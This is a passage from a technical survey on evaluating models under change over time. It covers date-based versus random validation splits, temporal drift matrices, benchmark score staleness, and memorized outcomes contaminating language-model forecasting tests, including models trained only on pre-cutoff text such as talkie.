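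The largest gain was on weekly Wikipedia page views, where the best pretrained model's error was 28% lower than the best classical method's. Wikipedia page views make up most of the training data of TimesFM, whose models ranked first on the daily and weekly series. TimesFM models ranked an average of 0.53 places ahead of Chronos models on Wikipedia series, but only 0.09 places ahead elsewhere. Moghadasi and Ghaderi attribute this to familiarity with the domain, although a design that suits series with sudden bursts could produce the same pattern. Familiarity is a real advantage for forecasting Wikipedia traffic, but it gives no reason to expect the same gain in a domain the model has not encountered.

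### Random and date-based test sets compared

Rubachev and colleagues measured how much the choice of test set matters for tabular models. Their benchmark, TabReD, has eight timestamped datasets on subjects such as insurance, house prices and delivery times. They made three splits by date and three random splits, keeping the sizes of the training, validation and test sets the same. They then trained four models from 15 random starting points each: a plain neural network, a network with a richer encoding of numbers (MLP-PLR), the retrieval model TabR, and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees.

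Scores were generally worse on the date-based test sets and varied more between runs, and the model rankings changed. XGBoost's lead over the neural networks shrank on six datasets, most clearly against MLP-PLR. TabR looked better on random test sets, where it beat the plain network on two datasets and XGBoost on a third.

Rubachev and colleagues suggest that tree ensembles may be less robust to shift, and may do well on random splits by exploiting leakage. For example, the house-price data include economic indicators from the time of each sale, so a tree could use them to identify sales from the same month and predict that month's typical price. However, the experiment cannot separate the effects of shift and leakage, because a random split removes the shift and adds the leakage at the same time.

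Tree ensembles are still worth using despite this result. In the main TabReD comparison, which used only date-based tests, XGBoost had an average rank of 2.9, better than any individual neural network. Only an ensemble of MLP-PLR networks ranked better, at 2.4.

### Choosing a model with a validation set

TabReD's standard procedure also selects the validation set by date. It trains on the earliest rows, uses the next ones to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and tests on the latest. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, kept the latest rows for testing and changed only how they divided the earlier rows into training and validation sets. Dividing them randomly instead of by date improved test scores by an average of 2.17% across 11 methods.

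Suppose the data before the test cover January to December, and the test begins the following January. The options then look like this:

| Split | Training data | Validation data | Newest training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabReD's order | January to September | October to December | Three months before the test |
| Random | Three quarters of the rows from the whole year | The remaining rows | Just before the test |
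| Cai and Ye's order | April to December | January to March | Just before the test |

TabReD's order has two disadvantages. The first is training lag, the time between the newest training data and the test data. The model never trains on the rows from October to December, which are probably the most similar to the test data. The second is validation bias, which arises when the validation data are closer in time to the training data than the test data are. In the example, the validation period begins right after the training period ends, but the test period begins three months later, so validation favours settings that work over a shorter time gap.

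Cai and Ye measured the two effects separately with three neural methods. With the same validation and test sets, reducing the lag improved scores by 1.62% on average. With the same training and test sets, reducing the validation bias improved them by 0.59%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on newer data, not from the randomness.

That suggests putting the oldest data in the validation set. This works if the data change about as much over three months backwards as over three months forwards. Moving the validation set to the other side of the training data lowered performance by 0.91%, less than the gain from reducing the lag. Cai and Ye's final date-based split improved on TabReD's by 2.18%, almost exactly as much as the random split did, and its scores varied less. Their standard deviation rose by 17%, compared with 154% for the random split. Part of that difference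 arises because the random figure covers three different splits and the date-based figure only one.

The gains also differed widely between datasets. For ModernNCA, another retrieval model, about nine tenths of the average gain from random splitting came from two of the eight datasets, Ecom Offers and Sberbank Housing, whose rows are the most unevenly distributed over time. On the other six, the change ranged from a loss of about 1% to a gain of just over 1%.

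Cai and Ye's result is consistent with TabReD's because the two experiments changed different parts of the data. A test set estimates how well the finished model will perform, so it has to be later than the training data. A random test set makes the model look better than it is. A validation set only has to select a good model. If leakage lowers every candidate's validation error by ten points, the error estimates are badly wrong, but the best candidate still ranks first. Random validation fails when leakage helps some candidates more than others, and only a later test set can reveal that. Cai and Ye had such a test set, so they could show that the random split worked.

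The advice to eliminate training lag can't be followed fully when outcomes arrive late. In the loan example, the newest usable loan is 90 days old on the prediction date, no matter how the lender splits the data.

Another way to reduce the lag is to choose the settings with date-based validation and then refit the model on the newest data. In *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, Baranovski (2026) studies how much weight to give each validation date when this procedure uses a sliding window and several dates. Giving all the weight to the latest date reduces the influence of outdated data but makes the choice of settings noisier. With K dates, the noise term in Baranovski's error bound is then √K times larger than with equal weights, or five times larger with 25 dates.

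In American earnings data from 1975 to 2025, the best single predictor of pay was sex until 1982 and education from 1983 onwards. With 2,000 workers a year, validation on the latest year alone detected the change almost at once, while weighting all years equally delayed detection until 1990. With 100 workers a year or fewer, the latest year alone was too noisy, and using it produced three to four times the excess error of validation that halved a year's weight for every five years of age.

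Departure hour was the best predictor of flight delays in 137 of 186 months from 2010 to 2025. Other predictors were best only briefly, usually for a month or two. Using only the latest month meant reacting to these short-lived changes, and equal weights did best once there were at least 250 flights a month. Recent validation data are therefore worth weighting more heavily when changes last and each period has many examples. The gradual rule was never the worst of the three in either record, so it is a reasonable default for a forecaster who doesn't know how long changes will last.

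## Measuring how fast a model goes out of date

A single test by date gives a model's score at only one distance in time from its training data. Researchers measure how the score changes with that distance by training models on data up to several cutoff dates, testing each model on several periods, and putting the results in a temporal drift matrix. Entry Mᵢⱼ is the score of a model trained on data through period i and tested on data from period j. The table shows an invented example, with scores as per cent accuracy.

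| Trained through | Tested on 2023 | Tested on 2024 | Tested on 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 90 | 84 | 80 |
| 2024 | 89 | 87 | 82 |
| 2025 | 89 | 86 | 84 |

Each row is one model, and each column is one test set. The diagonal (90, 87, 84) gives each model's score on held-out examples from the newest period in its training data. Cells to the right of the diagonal are scores on data newer than the model's training data, and cells to the left are scores on data from earlier periods.

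### Staleness and harder data

The 2023 model scores 90% on 2023 data and 80% on 2025 data, but its age does not explain the whole drop. A model trained through 2025 scores only 84% on the 2025 data, so those data are harder even for an up-to-date model. The 10 points split into

(90 − 84) + (84 − 80) = 6 + 4,

where 6 points come from harder data and 4 from staleness. In general, the staleness of model i on period j is Mⱼⱼ − Mᵢⱼ, which compares two cells in the same column. A row on its own cannot separate staleness from difficulty.

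The mail filter's extra error after concept drift split the same way, with the best possible rule as the reference. Nobody knows that rule for real data, so a retrained model has to serve as the reference instead. If the retrained model is poor, the data will seem harder to predict than they are, and the old model will seem less out of date than it is. If the retrained model had more training data in total, part of its advantage comes from the amount of data rather than how recent the data are.

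A model can also go stale while its score stays level. Suppose the 2023 model had scored 90% in both years and the 2025 model 94% on 2025 data. The old model would again be 4 points stale, but its score would not have fallen because the 2025 data was easier. Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, tested for both effects on several English-language tasks. A fixed model got worse on later text in some tasks but not others, while training on more recent text improved the score for a given period in every case.

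Many published figures compare one model's performance across different test periods. For example, *TimeLMs* (2022) reports that a language model trained on tweets up to early 2020 did 13.68% worse on tweets from late 2021 than on those from the last period in its training data. This difference includes any change in how predictable tweets are, so it doesn't measure staleness alone.

An outdated answer key can distort a column as well. If a test from 2022 asks who leads a country that has since changed leaders, an up-to-date model is marked wrong and a stale one is marked right. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) measures this by comparing each model's answers with both the benchmark's stored answers and current ones found online. Agarwal and Nenkova avoided the problem by choosing tasks whose correct labels do not depend on the date.

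### The Wild-Time benchmark

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) is an early benchmark for tests of this kind, with six tasks from five dated datasets. Its main test splits the data at one fixed date. A second version uses a rolling origin and tests on the next few periods, which fills in the part of a drift matrix just right of the diagonal.

The best-known task is to tell male from female students in American high-school yearbook portraits. A model trained on portraits from 1930 to 1970 correctly classified 97.99% of held-out portraits from those years, but only 79.50% of later ones. In the worst later period, its accuracy was 63%.

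Yao and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of all periods to check whether the later data were simply harder. The last column of the table gives the results on the later data.

| Task | Earlier period | Later period | Later period, after training on all periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, from yearbook portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 94.6 |
| Land use, from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 57.8 |
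| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.2 |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 90.9 | 72.9 | 91.0 |
| Topic of a news story, from its headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 78.1 |
| Subject of a research paper, from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 52.1 |

(AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. The other scores are accuracies.)

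On five tasks, training on all periods recovered most or all of the lost performance, so most of the drop came from the models being out of date. The exception was hospital readmission, where training on all periods did no better on later patients. The drop of nearly 12 points there seems to come from the later data being harder to predict.

These drops are weak evidence of how fast models age in general, because Yao and colleagues included only datasets on which performance fell substantially. The hospital records came from the MIMIC-IV database, on which *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (2023) found fairly stable performance. How fast a model ages probably depends as much on the task and the choice of inputs as on the source of the data.

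Yao and colleagues then tried 13 training methods, including several designed for changing data, and none was consistently better than ordinary empirical risk minimization. Updating a model period by period, for example, raised accuracy on paper titles from 46% to 50% but lowered it on satellite images from 54% to 44%. A version of invariant risk minimization that used stretches of time as environments raised accuracy by one percentage point on the yearbook portraits but lowered it by ten on the paper titles.

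### Scoring a model against its retrained version

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, built the column comparison into a set of metrics. Let A(t, u) be the accuracy on period u of a model trained at time t. The temporal transfer ratio is

g(t, u) = A(t, u) / A(u, u), capped at 1.

In the invented matrix, the 2023 model's ratio is 84/87, or 96.6%, on 2024 data and 80/84, or 95.2%, on 2025 data. Three further metrics describe how a model ages:

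- The Temporal Adaptation Score is the model's average accuracy over the next few periods, divided by the average accuracy of the models retrained for those periods. For the 2023 model it is (84 + 80) / (87 + 84), or 95.9%.
- The Stability Horizon is the longest gap at which the transfer ratio is still above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 96%, the 2023 model has a horizon of one year.
- The Drift Horizon is the time until a running total of changes in accuracy passes a limit. Each period adds the absolute difference between the model's current accuracy and its starting accuracy, minus a small allowance for noise, and the total never goes below zero.

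The Drift Horizon compares the model with its own starting score, so it does not correct for difficulty, and it counts even an improvement as drift. The Stability Horizon also has a weakness, because its definition gives a horizon of at least five years to a model that fell below the threshold after one year and recovered in the fifth.

Around 1970, one model's accuracy on yearbook portraits was about 99% for current portraits and 77% for later ones, and its Temporal Adaptation Score was about 90%. That score implies that models retrained for the later years averaged about 86%, so roughly 13 of the 22 points lost came from harder data and 9 from staleness. With Wild-Time's mixed training as the reference, staleness accounts for a much larger share, about 15 of 18 points. The two results cover different test years, and Wild-Time's reference model, trained on all periods at once, is stronger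 than one trained for a single year.

Iovine and colleagues compared six training methods on Wild-Time's satellite images. The method with the highest accuracy on current images, 32.8%, had a Temporal Adaptation Score of only 63% and a Stability Horizon of 2.9 years. Simple fine-tuning, which continues training on each new year's data, was almost as accurate, at 32.5%, and had a score of 76% and a horizon of 5.1 years. The threshold for stability was generous, since a model could be 40% less accurate than the retrained model and still count as stable.

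Drift Horizons were between 6.0 and 6.7 years for all six methods, which Iovine and colleagues interpret as a common limit on adaptation. A likelier explanation is that the test window covered only six years, and the researchers recorded a 7 whenever a model did not reach the drift threshold in that time. For fine-tuning, eight of the ten starting years have a 7, so in most cases the test did not find enough drift to measure a horizon.

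A relative score can also rank a less accurate model higher. Synaptic intelligence, a method that discourages changes to parameters that mattered for earlier data, had the best Temporal Adaptation Score, at 80%, but its accuracy on future images was 26.8%, slightly below fine-tuning's 27.1%. Someone choosing a model should look at future accuracy first, and use the relative score to decide whether retraining would help.

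### Accuracy within the period and decay afterwards

Holzinger and Colletti filled in drift matrices for many kinds of neural network, to find out whether a model's design affects how fast it ages. They used three datasets:

- 37,921 yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013, in yearly slices, with the same task as in Wild-Time.
- 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, in half-yearly slices. The task is to predict the star rating from the text. The score is a squared error that gives each rating equal weight, so lower is better.
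- Titles and abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, from 2000 to 2025, in yearly slices. The task is to assign papers to seven subject areas, and the score is the average AUC.

The image models included multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), whose design does not encode which pixels are neighbours, and convolutional networks (CNNs), which detect the same small patterns everywhere in a picture. The others were residual networks, vision transformers and nine pretrained image encoders. The text models were feed-forward networks that do not use word order, convolutional and recurrent networks, transformers and pretrained text encoders. Holzinger and Colletti froze the pretrained encoders and trained only a small output layer on top.

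The main measure, decay, is the average of the diagonal minus the average of all future cells (or the reverse, when the score is an error). The table gives the results for some of the models.

| Task | Model | Within the period | Later periods | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook accuracy (%) | Large CNN | 93 | 79 | 14 |
| | Small MLP | 69 | 62 | 7 |
| | DINOv3, a frozen encoder | 66 | 58 | 8 |
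| Amazon error | Small transformer | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.090 |
| | Medium recurrent network | 0.696 | 0.824 | 0.128 |
| | Small feed-forward network | 0.766 | 0.841 | 0.075 |
| | DeBERTa-v3, a frozen encoder | 0.806 | 0.849 | 0.043 |

The models that fitted their own period best generally lost the most performance afterwards. Holzinger and Colletti argue that a strong inductive bias helps a network find small, highly informative details, which are often specific to their time. They support this with maps of the pixels that most affect each network's output. A CNN trained through 1950 used areas scattered over the cheeks and mouth, while one trained through 1970 relied on two compact spots at the eyes. The MLP used the whole frame, including the background. A detail such as eye make-up could separate the sexes very well in one decade and poorly in another, whereas performance based on a cruder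 cue would drop less. Similarly, a recurrent network can learn exactly how reviewers phrase praise and complaints, then perform worse when that phrasing changes.

The explanation is plausible, but the yearbook results give it only limited support. MLPs have no bias towards local details, yet the medium and large ones decayed by 12.7 and 12.2 points, close to the CNNs' 12.3 to 13.9. Only the small MLP was steady, and it had little accuracy to lose, since guessing gives 50%. It lost 37% of its margin over guessing, compared with 32% for the large CNN. The maps also don't show which details stopped being predictive. The Amazon results are better evidence because the feed-forward networks were steadier than the recurrent ones at a level of error far from that of guessing.

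Like any comparison with the diagonal, decay mixes staleness with differences in difficulty between test years. In the invented matrix, the diagonal averages 87 and the future cells average 82, so the decay is 5 points. Replacing each future cell with the diagonal score in its column removes all staleness, but the future cells then average 85, which still gives a decay of 2 points. This decay remains because the latest year, which is also the hardest, appears in two of the three future cells but only one of the three diagonal cells.

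In the yearbook data, difficulty varies so much between years that a model can score higher on later portraits than on those from its last training year. The large CNN trained through 1944 scored 97% on that year's portraits and 80% on later ones. When trained through 1978, it scored 86% on that year's portraits and 91% on later ones, and 17 of the other 20 models also scored higher on the later portraits. Portraits from the late 1970s were evidently hard to classify, which agrees with the large share of difficulty that Iovine and colleagues found around 1970. The scores for 1905 are all multiples of 10%, which suggests a test set of only a few portraits, yet that year counts as much in the diagonal average as any other.

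A model that decays quickly can still be more accurate on later data than one that decays slowly, so fast decay is not a reason to reject it. The large CNN lost twice as many points as the small MLP but was still 17 points more accurate on later portraits. Among the Amazon models, the small transformer had one of the lowest errors within the period and the lowest on later reviews. Rankings sometimes changed. Among models trained only on reviews from early 2014, recurrent networks had an error of 1.10 on later reviews, compared with 0.99 for feed-forward networks, but recurrent networks were ahead again at the 2017 cutoff. On three medical datasets, *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* found that logistic regression, a simple linear method, overtook more complex models after 30, 5 and 4 years. A simpler model is therefore worth considering if nobody will retrain it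 for a long time.

On the arXiv papers, the feed-forward, convolutional, recurrent and transformer families all scored between 97% and 98% within the period and lost about 3 points later. DeBERTa-v3, the steadiest model on Amazon reviews, lost 6.5 points. The four families performed similarly because they all took their input from the same frozen text encoder, RoBERTa, which came out in 2019. A network "trained through 2008" therefore already drew on a decade of later language. This leakage probably makes the models look more durable than models built in 2008 would have been.

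### Web text from 2013 to 2025

Language models learn mostly from web pages, so how quickly they go out of date depends on how fast the web changes. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) measured the rate of change in three large training collections, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC. All three come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and start in 2013. FineWeb-Edu runs to 2025, Nemotron-CC to 2024 and DCLM-Baseline to 2022.

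Documents became longer and easier to compress over the years. Their mix of topics, mix of parts of speech, and average position in an embedding space (where texts with similar meanings are close together) all moved steadily away from those of 2013. The shift within one collection was as large as the distance in 2013 between DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC, which different teams had filtered in different ways.

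Some of this change comes from how the archive was collected rather than from the web itself. The sharpest yearly change in topics came in 2017, when the number of distinct websites doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two collections. Common Crawl had just widened its coverage to pages within two links of a list of the million most popular sites. AI-written text is another source. In the two collections that cover the period, its estimated share was flat until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and then rose sharply, as did the use of telltale expressions such as "delve". The other trends began years earlier, so AI text could have added to them but did not start them.

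To find out whether these shifts matter to a model, Thomas and colleagues trained a separate language model of 411 million parameters on each year of each collection, always with 8.2 billion tokens. They then computed the excess loss

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t),

where L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of the model trained on year s. This is the column comparison again, so it measures staleness and leaves out difficulty. Because every model had the same amount of data, the newer models had no advantage in quantity.

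Excess loss was smallest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly with the gap. A model trained on an earlier year also had higher excess loss on a later year than the later year's model had on the earlier year. Thomas and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the one-way nature of time but did not test a mechanism. One plausible reason is that pages from 2020 still discuss the events and products of 2015, but not the reverse. The asymmetry is separate from the gap between reading text forwards and backwards. Deployed models are always used on later text, the direction in which excess loss is larger, so a test on older text, even text absent from the training data, will tend to understate the loss on future text.

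### When test scores go out of date

A benchmark score also goes out of date, because it measures performance on questions from particular dates. Thomas and colleagues collected 12 benchmarks of dated questions, the earliest from 1999 and the latest from 2025, on subjects such as medicine, law, patents and software vulnerabilities. They tested 13 open models from four families. Six of the models can also write out their reasoning before answering, and the researchers counted those runs as separate models, for a total of 19.

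On some tasks, models score higher on newer test data than on older data. Two OpenAI models from 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, did better on later news in a benchmark of news questions from 2007 to 2020. This is probably because there is more text online about the news of 2019 than about that of 2008. Staleness cannot explain the rise, since every question is years older than the models. Two Gemma 3 models were also better at spotting false Reddit posts from later years in a dataset covering 2012 to 2019, which ends well before the models' training cutoff. However, the two GPT-5.6 models did worse on newer papers in a task that asks which source a scientific passage cites.

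Recent scores predicted the next period's score better than older ones did, whether scores were rising or falling. With yearly scores, the prediction error grew steadily as the age of the score used increased from one year to eight. The error grew faster on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that adds new problems every month. One-month-old scores differed from the next month's score by 8.2 percentage points on average, and 12-month-old scores differed from it by 18.7.

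Benchmarks usually pool questions from all dates into one average. Thomas and colleagues tested how well the mean of all past scores predicts the next one, and compared it with three other kinds of forecast. The first repeats the latest score. The second, exponential smoothing, averages past scores but gives older ones less weight. The third uses Chronos-2, a time-series foundation model, to predict a language model's next score from its past scores. The table gives the average error of each forecast in percentage points.

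| Forecast | 12 benchmarks, next year | 10 benchmarks, next month | LiveCodeBench, next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Latest score | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

Using only the latest yearly score cut the error by about a third, and Chronos-2 improved on that only slightly. With monthly scores, every time-series method did better than the latest score alone. Chronos-2 had 38% less error than the historical mean, while the latest score had 20% less. Noise probably explains the difference between the yearly and monthly results, as it did in Baranovski's tests with small validation sets. A month contains fewer questions than a year, so averaging several recent months helps.

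On LiveCodeBench, the latest score was the best forecast even at monthly intervals, because scores changed so much from month to month that older ones did little to improve the forecast. The latest score also had 39% to 49% less error than the historical mean when the researchers used only months after each model's training cutoff, so its advantage does not depend on problems the models might have seen in training.

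### Choosing a model from dated scores

The age of a score matters most when it changes which model looks best. The worst failure Thomas and colleagues found was on a benchmark that asks for a research paper's subject category, given its title, using papers from 2007 to 2022. Ranking the 19 models by their historical mean selected Llama-3.1-70B in all 11 test years, but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with reasoning on, was best in 10 of them. Qwen3 had overtaken Llama on newer papers, but the older papers kept Llama's average higher.

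They repeated the exercise for shortlists of different sizes drawn from the 19 models. With yearly scores, both the latest score and Chronos-2 picked the best model more often than the historical mean did, and roughly halved the share of choices that turned out more than two percentage points worse than the best available model.

With monthly scores, Chronos-2 still improved the choice of model, but using the latest score as the forecast led to a worse choice than using the historical mean, even though the latest score was more accurate. As with leakage in a validation set, an error that affects all models equally leaves their order unchanged, but small unequal errors can reverse it. If two models will score 70% and 68%, forecasts of 68.9% and 69.1% are each off by only 1.1 points, yet they lead to choosing the wrong model.

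Thomas and colleagues subtracted the average error across all 19 models in each period. The latest monthly score's advantage over the historical mean then shrank from 20% to 3%, while Chronos-2 kept an advantage of 23%. The latest score had mostly reflected how easy or hard that month's questions were for every model. A weighted average of recent months is therefore a safer basis for choosing between models than the last month alone.

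## Testing language models on events after their training data

A forecasting test is fair only if the forecaster has no access to the outcome. This is hard to ensure for a language model, because its training text may include reports of what happened. Suppose someone asks a model released in 2026 to forecast the 2020 American presidential election from polls taken in 2019. The polls predate the election, so they don't reveal the result, but the model's training text includes years of articles about it.

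### Recall that passes for forecasting

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, describe the difficulty in terms of a model's parameters. Let θ be the parameters after training on all the text, and let θₜ be the parameters that the same training would have produced using only text available at date t. The researcher wants the forecast from θₜ but can only observe the forecast from θ.

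Knowing about later events does not change the answer to some tasks, such as naming the company in a 2007 news story. But a model trained on accounts of the 2008 crisis may rate a 2007 article about housing as more negative than it otherwise would. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether a human analyst would answer differently after learning what came next. If so, testing the model on that task is unreliable for dates inside its training period.

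When a language model forecasts events whose outcomes may be in its training data, its score doesn't show how skilled it is at forecasting. A model with no skill could score highly by recalling the outcomes. A low score is also inconclusive, because a model that has memorized an outcome may imitate someone who doesn't know it.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues found extensive recall in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a training cutoff of October 2023. It reproduced the exact level of the S&P 500 stock index on some dates, and American unemployment rates to a tenth of a percentage point. They found no such recall for dates after the cutoff.

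### Telling a model to ignore what came later

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to use only information from before a certain date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether American economic growth would exceed 2.5% in a given quarter. Growth exceeded that rate in about half of the quarters. The model was right for 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of later quarters before its real training cutoff, so the instruction made no visible difference. After the real cutoff, it was right only 40% of the time. That figure covers at most about eight quarters, so it is imprecise, but it is clearly far below 98%.

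Hiding the names and dates in a document works little better. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked all names, numbers, places and dates in a transcript of a company's call with investors, but GPT-4o still identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018. It also identified the company in every masked call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) adds that instructions to ignore later knowledge are especially unreliable when that knowledge is only causally related to the question. For example, a model told not to mention the pandemic might comply but still give a gloomy forecast for airlines in 2020.

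An instruction to ignore later events also assumes that the model can tell which events are later. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman tested this in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (November 2025). They asked GPT-4.1 for the year of each event and kept the events it dated correctly. They then asked it to put shuffled lists of these events in chronological order, with 20 trials for each list length. It ordered every pair correctly, but only 45% of lists of five events, 10% of lists of ten, and none of the lists of 20.

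This is a strict standard, since one swapped pair makes a whole list wrong. For lists of 20, the rank correlation between the model's order and the true order was still 0.96, so most events were near their proper places. In another task, which was closer to ignoring the future, the model had to select the American presidents who met some condition, such as being born in Ohio, and then put them in order. Most failures came from the selection step.

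GPT-5, with medium or high reasoning effort, made no errors on either task, so a poor grasp of chronology is probably not the main obstacle for newer models. But an instruction does not change a model's parameters, and a model that dates the 2008 crisis correctly may still be influenced by it when rating an article from 2007.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

The remaining option is to test only on events after the cutoff, which requires knowing the cutoff date. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that a modern model's effective cutoff, the date up to which it has the relevant knowledge, can differ from the one its developer reports.

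A model's effective cutoff can plausibly differ by subject as well, because people write about some events much sooner than others. Many articles about a national election appear online within hours, while a change in a small country's tax law may take a year to reach textbooks and forums. A model with a single stated cutoff could then be up to date on the election and a year behind on the tax law. GPT-4o's stronger recall of stock prices for prominent companies fits this explanation. A few misdated documents can also push the effective cutoff past the stated one for the subjects they cover.

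Lopez-Lira and colleagues recommend checking for recall in each new setting, for example by asking the model for the values of the series month by month. If the model recalls the values, a fair test on them is ruled out, but a failure to recall them is weaker evidence that the test is fair, because a different prompt might still elicit them.

### Models built from dated text

Researchers can avoid the problem by training a model only on text from before a chosen date, which amounts to building θₜ. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) did this for every year from 1999 to 2024 in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*. Their ChronoBERT models turn text into numerical representations, and their ChronoGPT models generate text. Old digital text is scarce, so they trained the first ChronoBERT on the same 7 billion tokens more than 70 times. Its scores on a standard test of language understanding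 still matched or exceeded those of BERT, a widely used model from 2018.

He and colleagues then used the models to measure how much later knowledge inflates one kind of forecast. They converted each day's headlines about a company into a vector, predicted the next day's share return with a regression fitted to earlier months, and simulated buying the tenth of shares with the highest predicted returns and selling the tenth with the lowest. From 2008 to 2023, ChronoBERT's return relative to risk was close to that of Llama 3.1, a much larger model whose training text covered most of the test period. Llama's better general language ability and later knowledge together added little, so the bias was probably small in this task, where the regression used only past returns and the language model was not asked to state an outcome. The result is weak evidence about tasks where the model can recall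 the answer.

TiMoE, the set of six small models that Faro and colleagues trained on two-year slices of web text, takes a modular approach. It combines the models that are eligible for the date of a question:

P(next token) = sum over eligible models k of wₖ × Pₖ(next token),

where the weights wₖ add up to 1. Models from later slices have no influence on the answer. On questions whose answers change over time, TiMoE was about 3% more accurate than models with 3 billion parameters that received the date only in the prompt. On eight general tests it averaged 49.6%, compared with 52.5% for one model trained on all the slices together. All six models were eligible for those tests, so the loss came from dividing up the training data, not from excluding later knowledge.

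Each page's slice depends on when a crawler collected it, so a page can be much older than its slice but not newer, as a cutoff requires. But each slice covers two years. If the slice containing the question's date is eligible, as the paper's description of the method suggests, the pages available for a question from early 2021 can include some from late 2022.

### talkie

The best-known model of this kind has a much earlier cutoff. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions, and released it in April 2026. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same design and amount of computing.

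talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests, though the two were similar on core language understanding and numeracy. On tests of knowledge, removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Part of the rest probably comes from poor scans. Levine and colleagues found that training on conventional machine transcriptions of old books was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, or about 70% after simple cleaning. More accurate modern transcription systems were unsuitable because they inserted modern facts into the text.

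Modern wording can also put a model trained on old text at a disadvantage, even when the subject is timeless. Luo and colleagues rewrote test questions about activities such as cooking and fishing in the style of about 1800. The score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. The score of their own 7-billion-parameter model, TypewriterLM, which has a 1913 cutoff, rose from 36% to 40%, while talkie's hardly changed.

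Levine and colleagues did not manage to exclude all later text from talkie's training data. When asked who was US president in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed some of his New Deal laws. (They attribute this answer to the 13-billion-parameter model in one place and to an earlier 7-billion-parameter version in another.) The larger model also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks can come from wrong dates in library catalogues, or from modern introductions and footnotes in old books. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to periodicals that the catalogue dated by their first year of publication.

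They also asked several historical models about 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025. The table gives the share of events for which each model could supply correct information that was not in the question.

| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
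| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.3 billion | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The leakage is small, but the models with the least leakage also recalled the least about their own period. A model that can't recall events from before its cutoff would show few leaks even if its training text contained a lot of material from after the cutoff, so the low figures at the bottom of the table are not evidence of cleaner data.

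Levine and colleagues planned to follow talkie with a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still described talkie as one of the largest models of its kind. Others include Ranke-4B, a family of models with training cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

### Low surprise at later text

A model with an early cutoff might assign a high probability to later text, forecast later events correctly, or produce an idea that nobody had published by its cutoff. These are separate abilities, and most measurements so far are of the probability of later text.

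Levine and colleagues measured talkie's log loss, in bits per byte of text, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times*. On average, this measure of surprise rose after the model's training cutoff, most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Text about the Second World War that leaked into the training data may have lowered the average for the 1940s.

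The rise reflects missing knowledge, not a general increase in how hard later descriptions are to predict. Luo and colleagues checked this on a similar set of events with Llama-3.1-8B, whose training text covers nearly the whole period. Its surprisal stayed flat, falling slightly for recent events, while that of the historical models rose around their cutoffs. Some of the missing knowledge is only vocabulary, since a report of a satellite launch contains words and phrases that were rare in 1930.

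A model can also show low surprise at a true statement without having forecast it, because its surprise at a false statement may be lower still. Suppose a model's surprise is low for both "Truman defeats Dewey", the result of the 1948 presidential election, and "Dewey defeats Truman", at 1.1 and 1.0 bits per byte. Each text is 20 bytes long, so the totals are 22 and 20 bits, and the model assigns the wrong result 2² = 4 times the probability of the right one.

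Low surprise also does not mean that a model can write good answers. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 866 questions about English-language writing from 1831 to 1930, with answers taken from texts of the time. When models were scored by the probability they gave to the true answers, talkie came first. It chose the right missing phrase or sentence 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for its modern twin. When the models had to write their own answers, the historical ones could not match commercial models, even though the questions covered talkie's own period, where it should have the greatest advantage.

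### Correct forecasts

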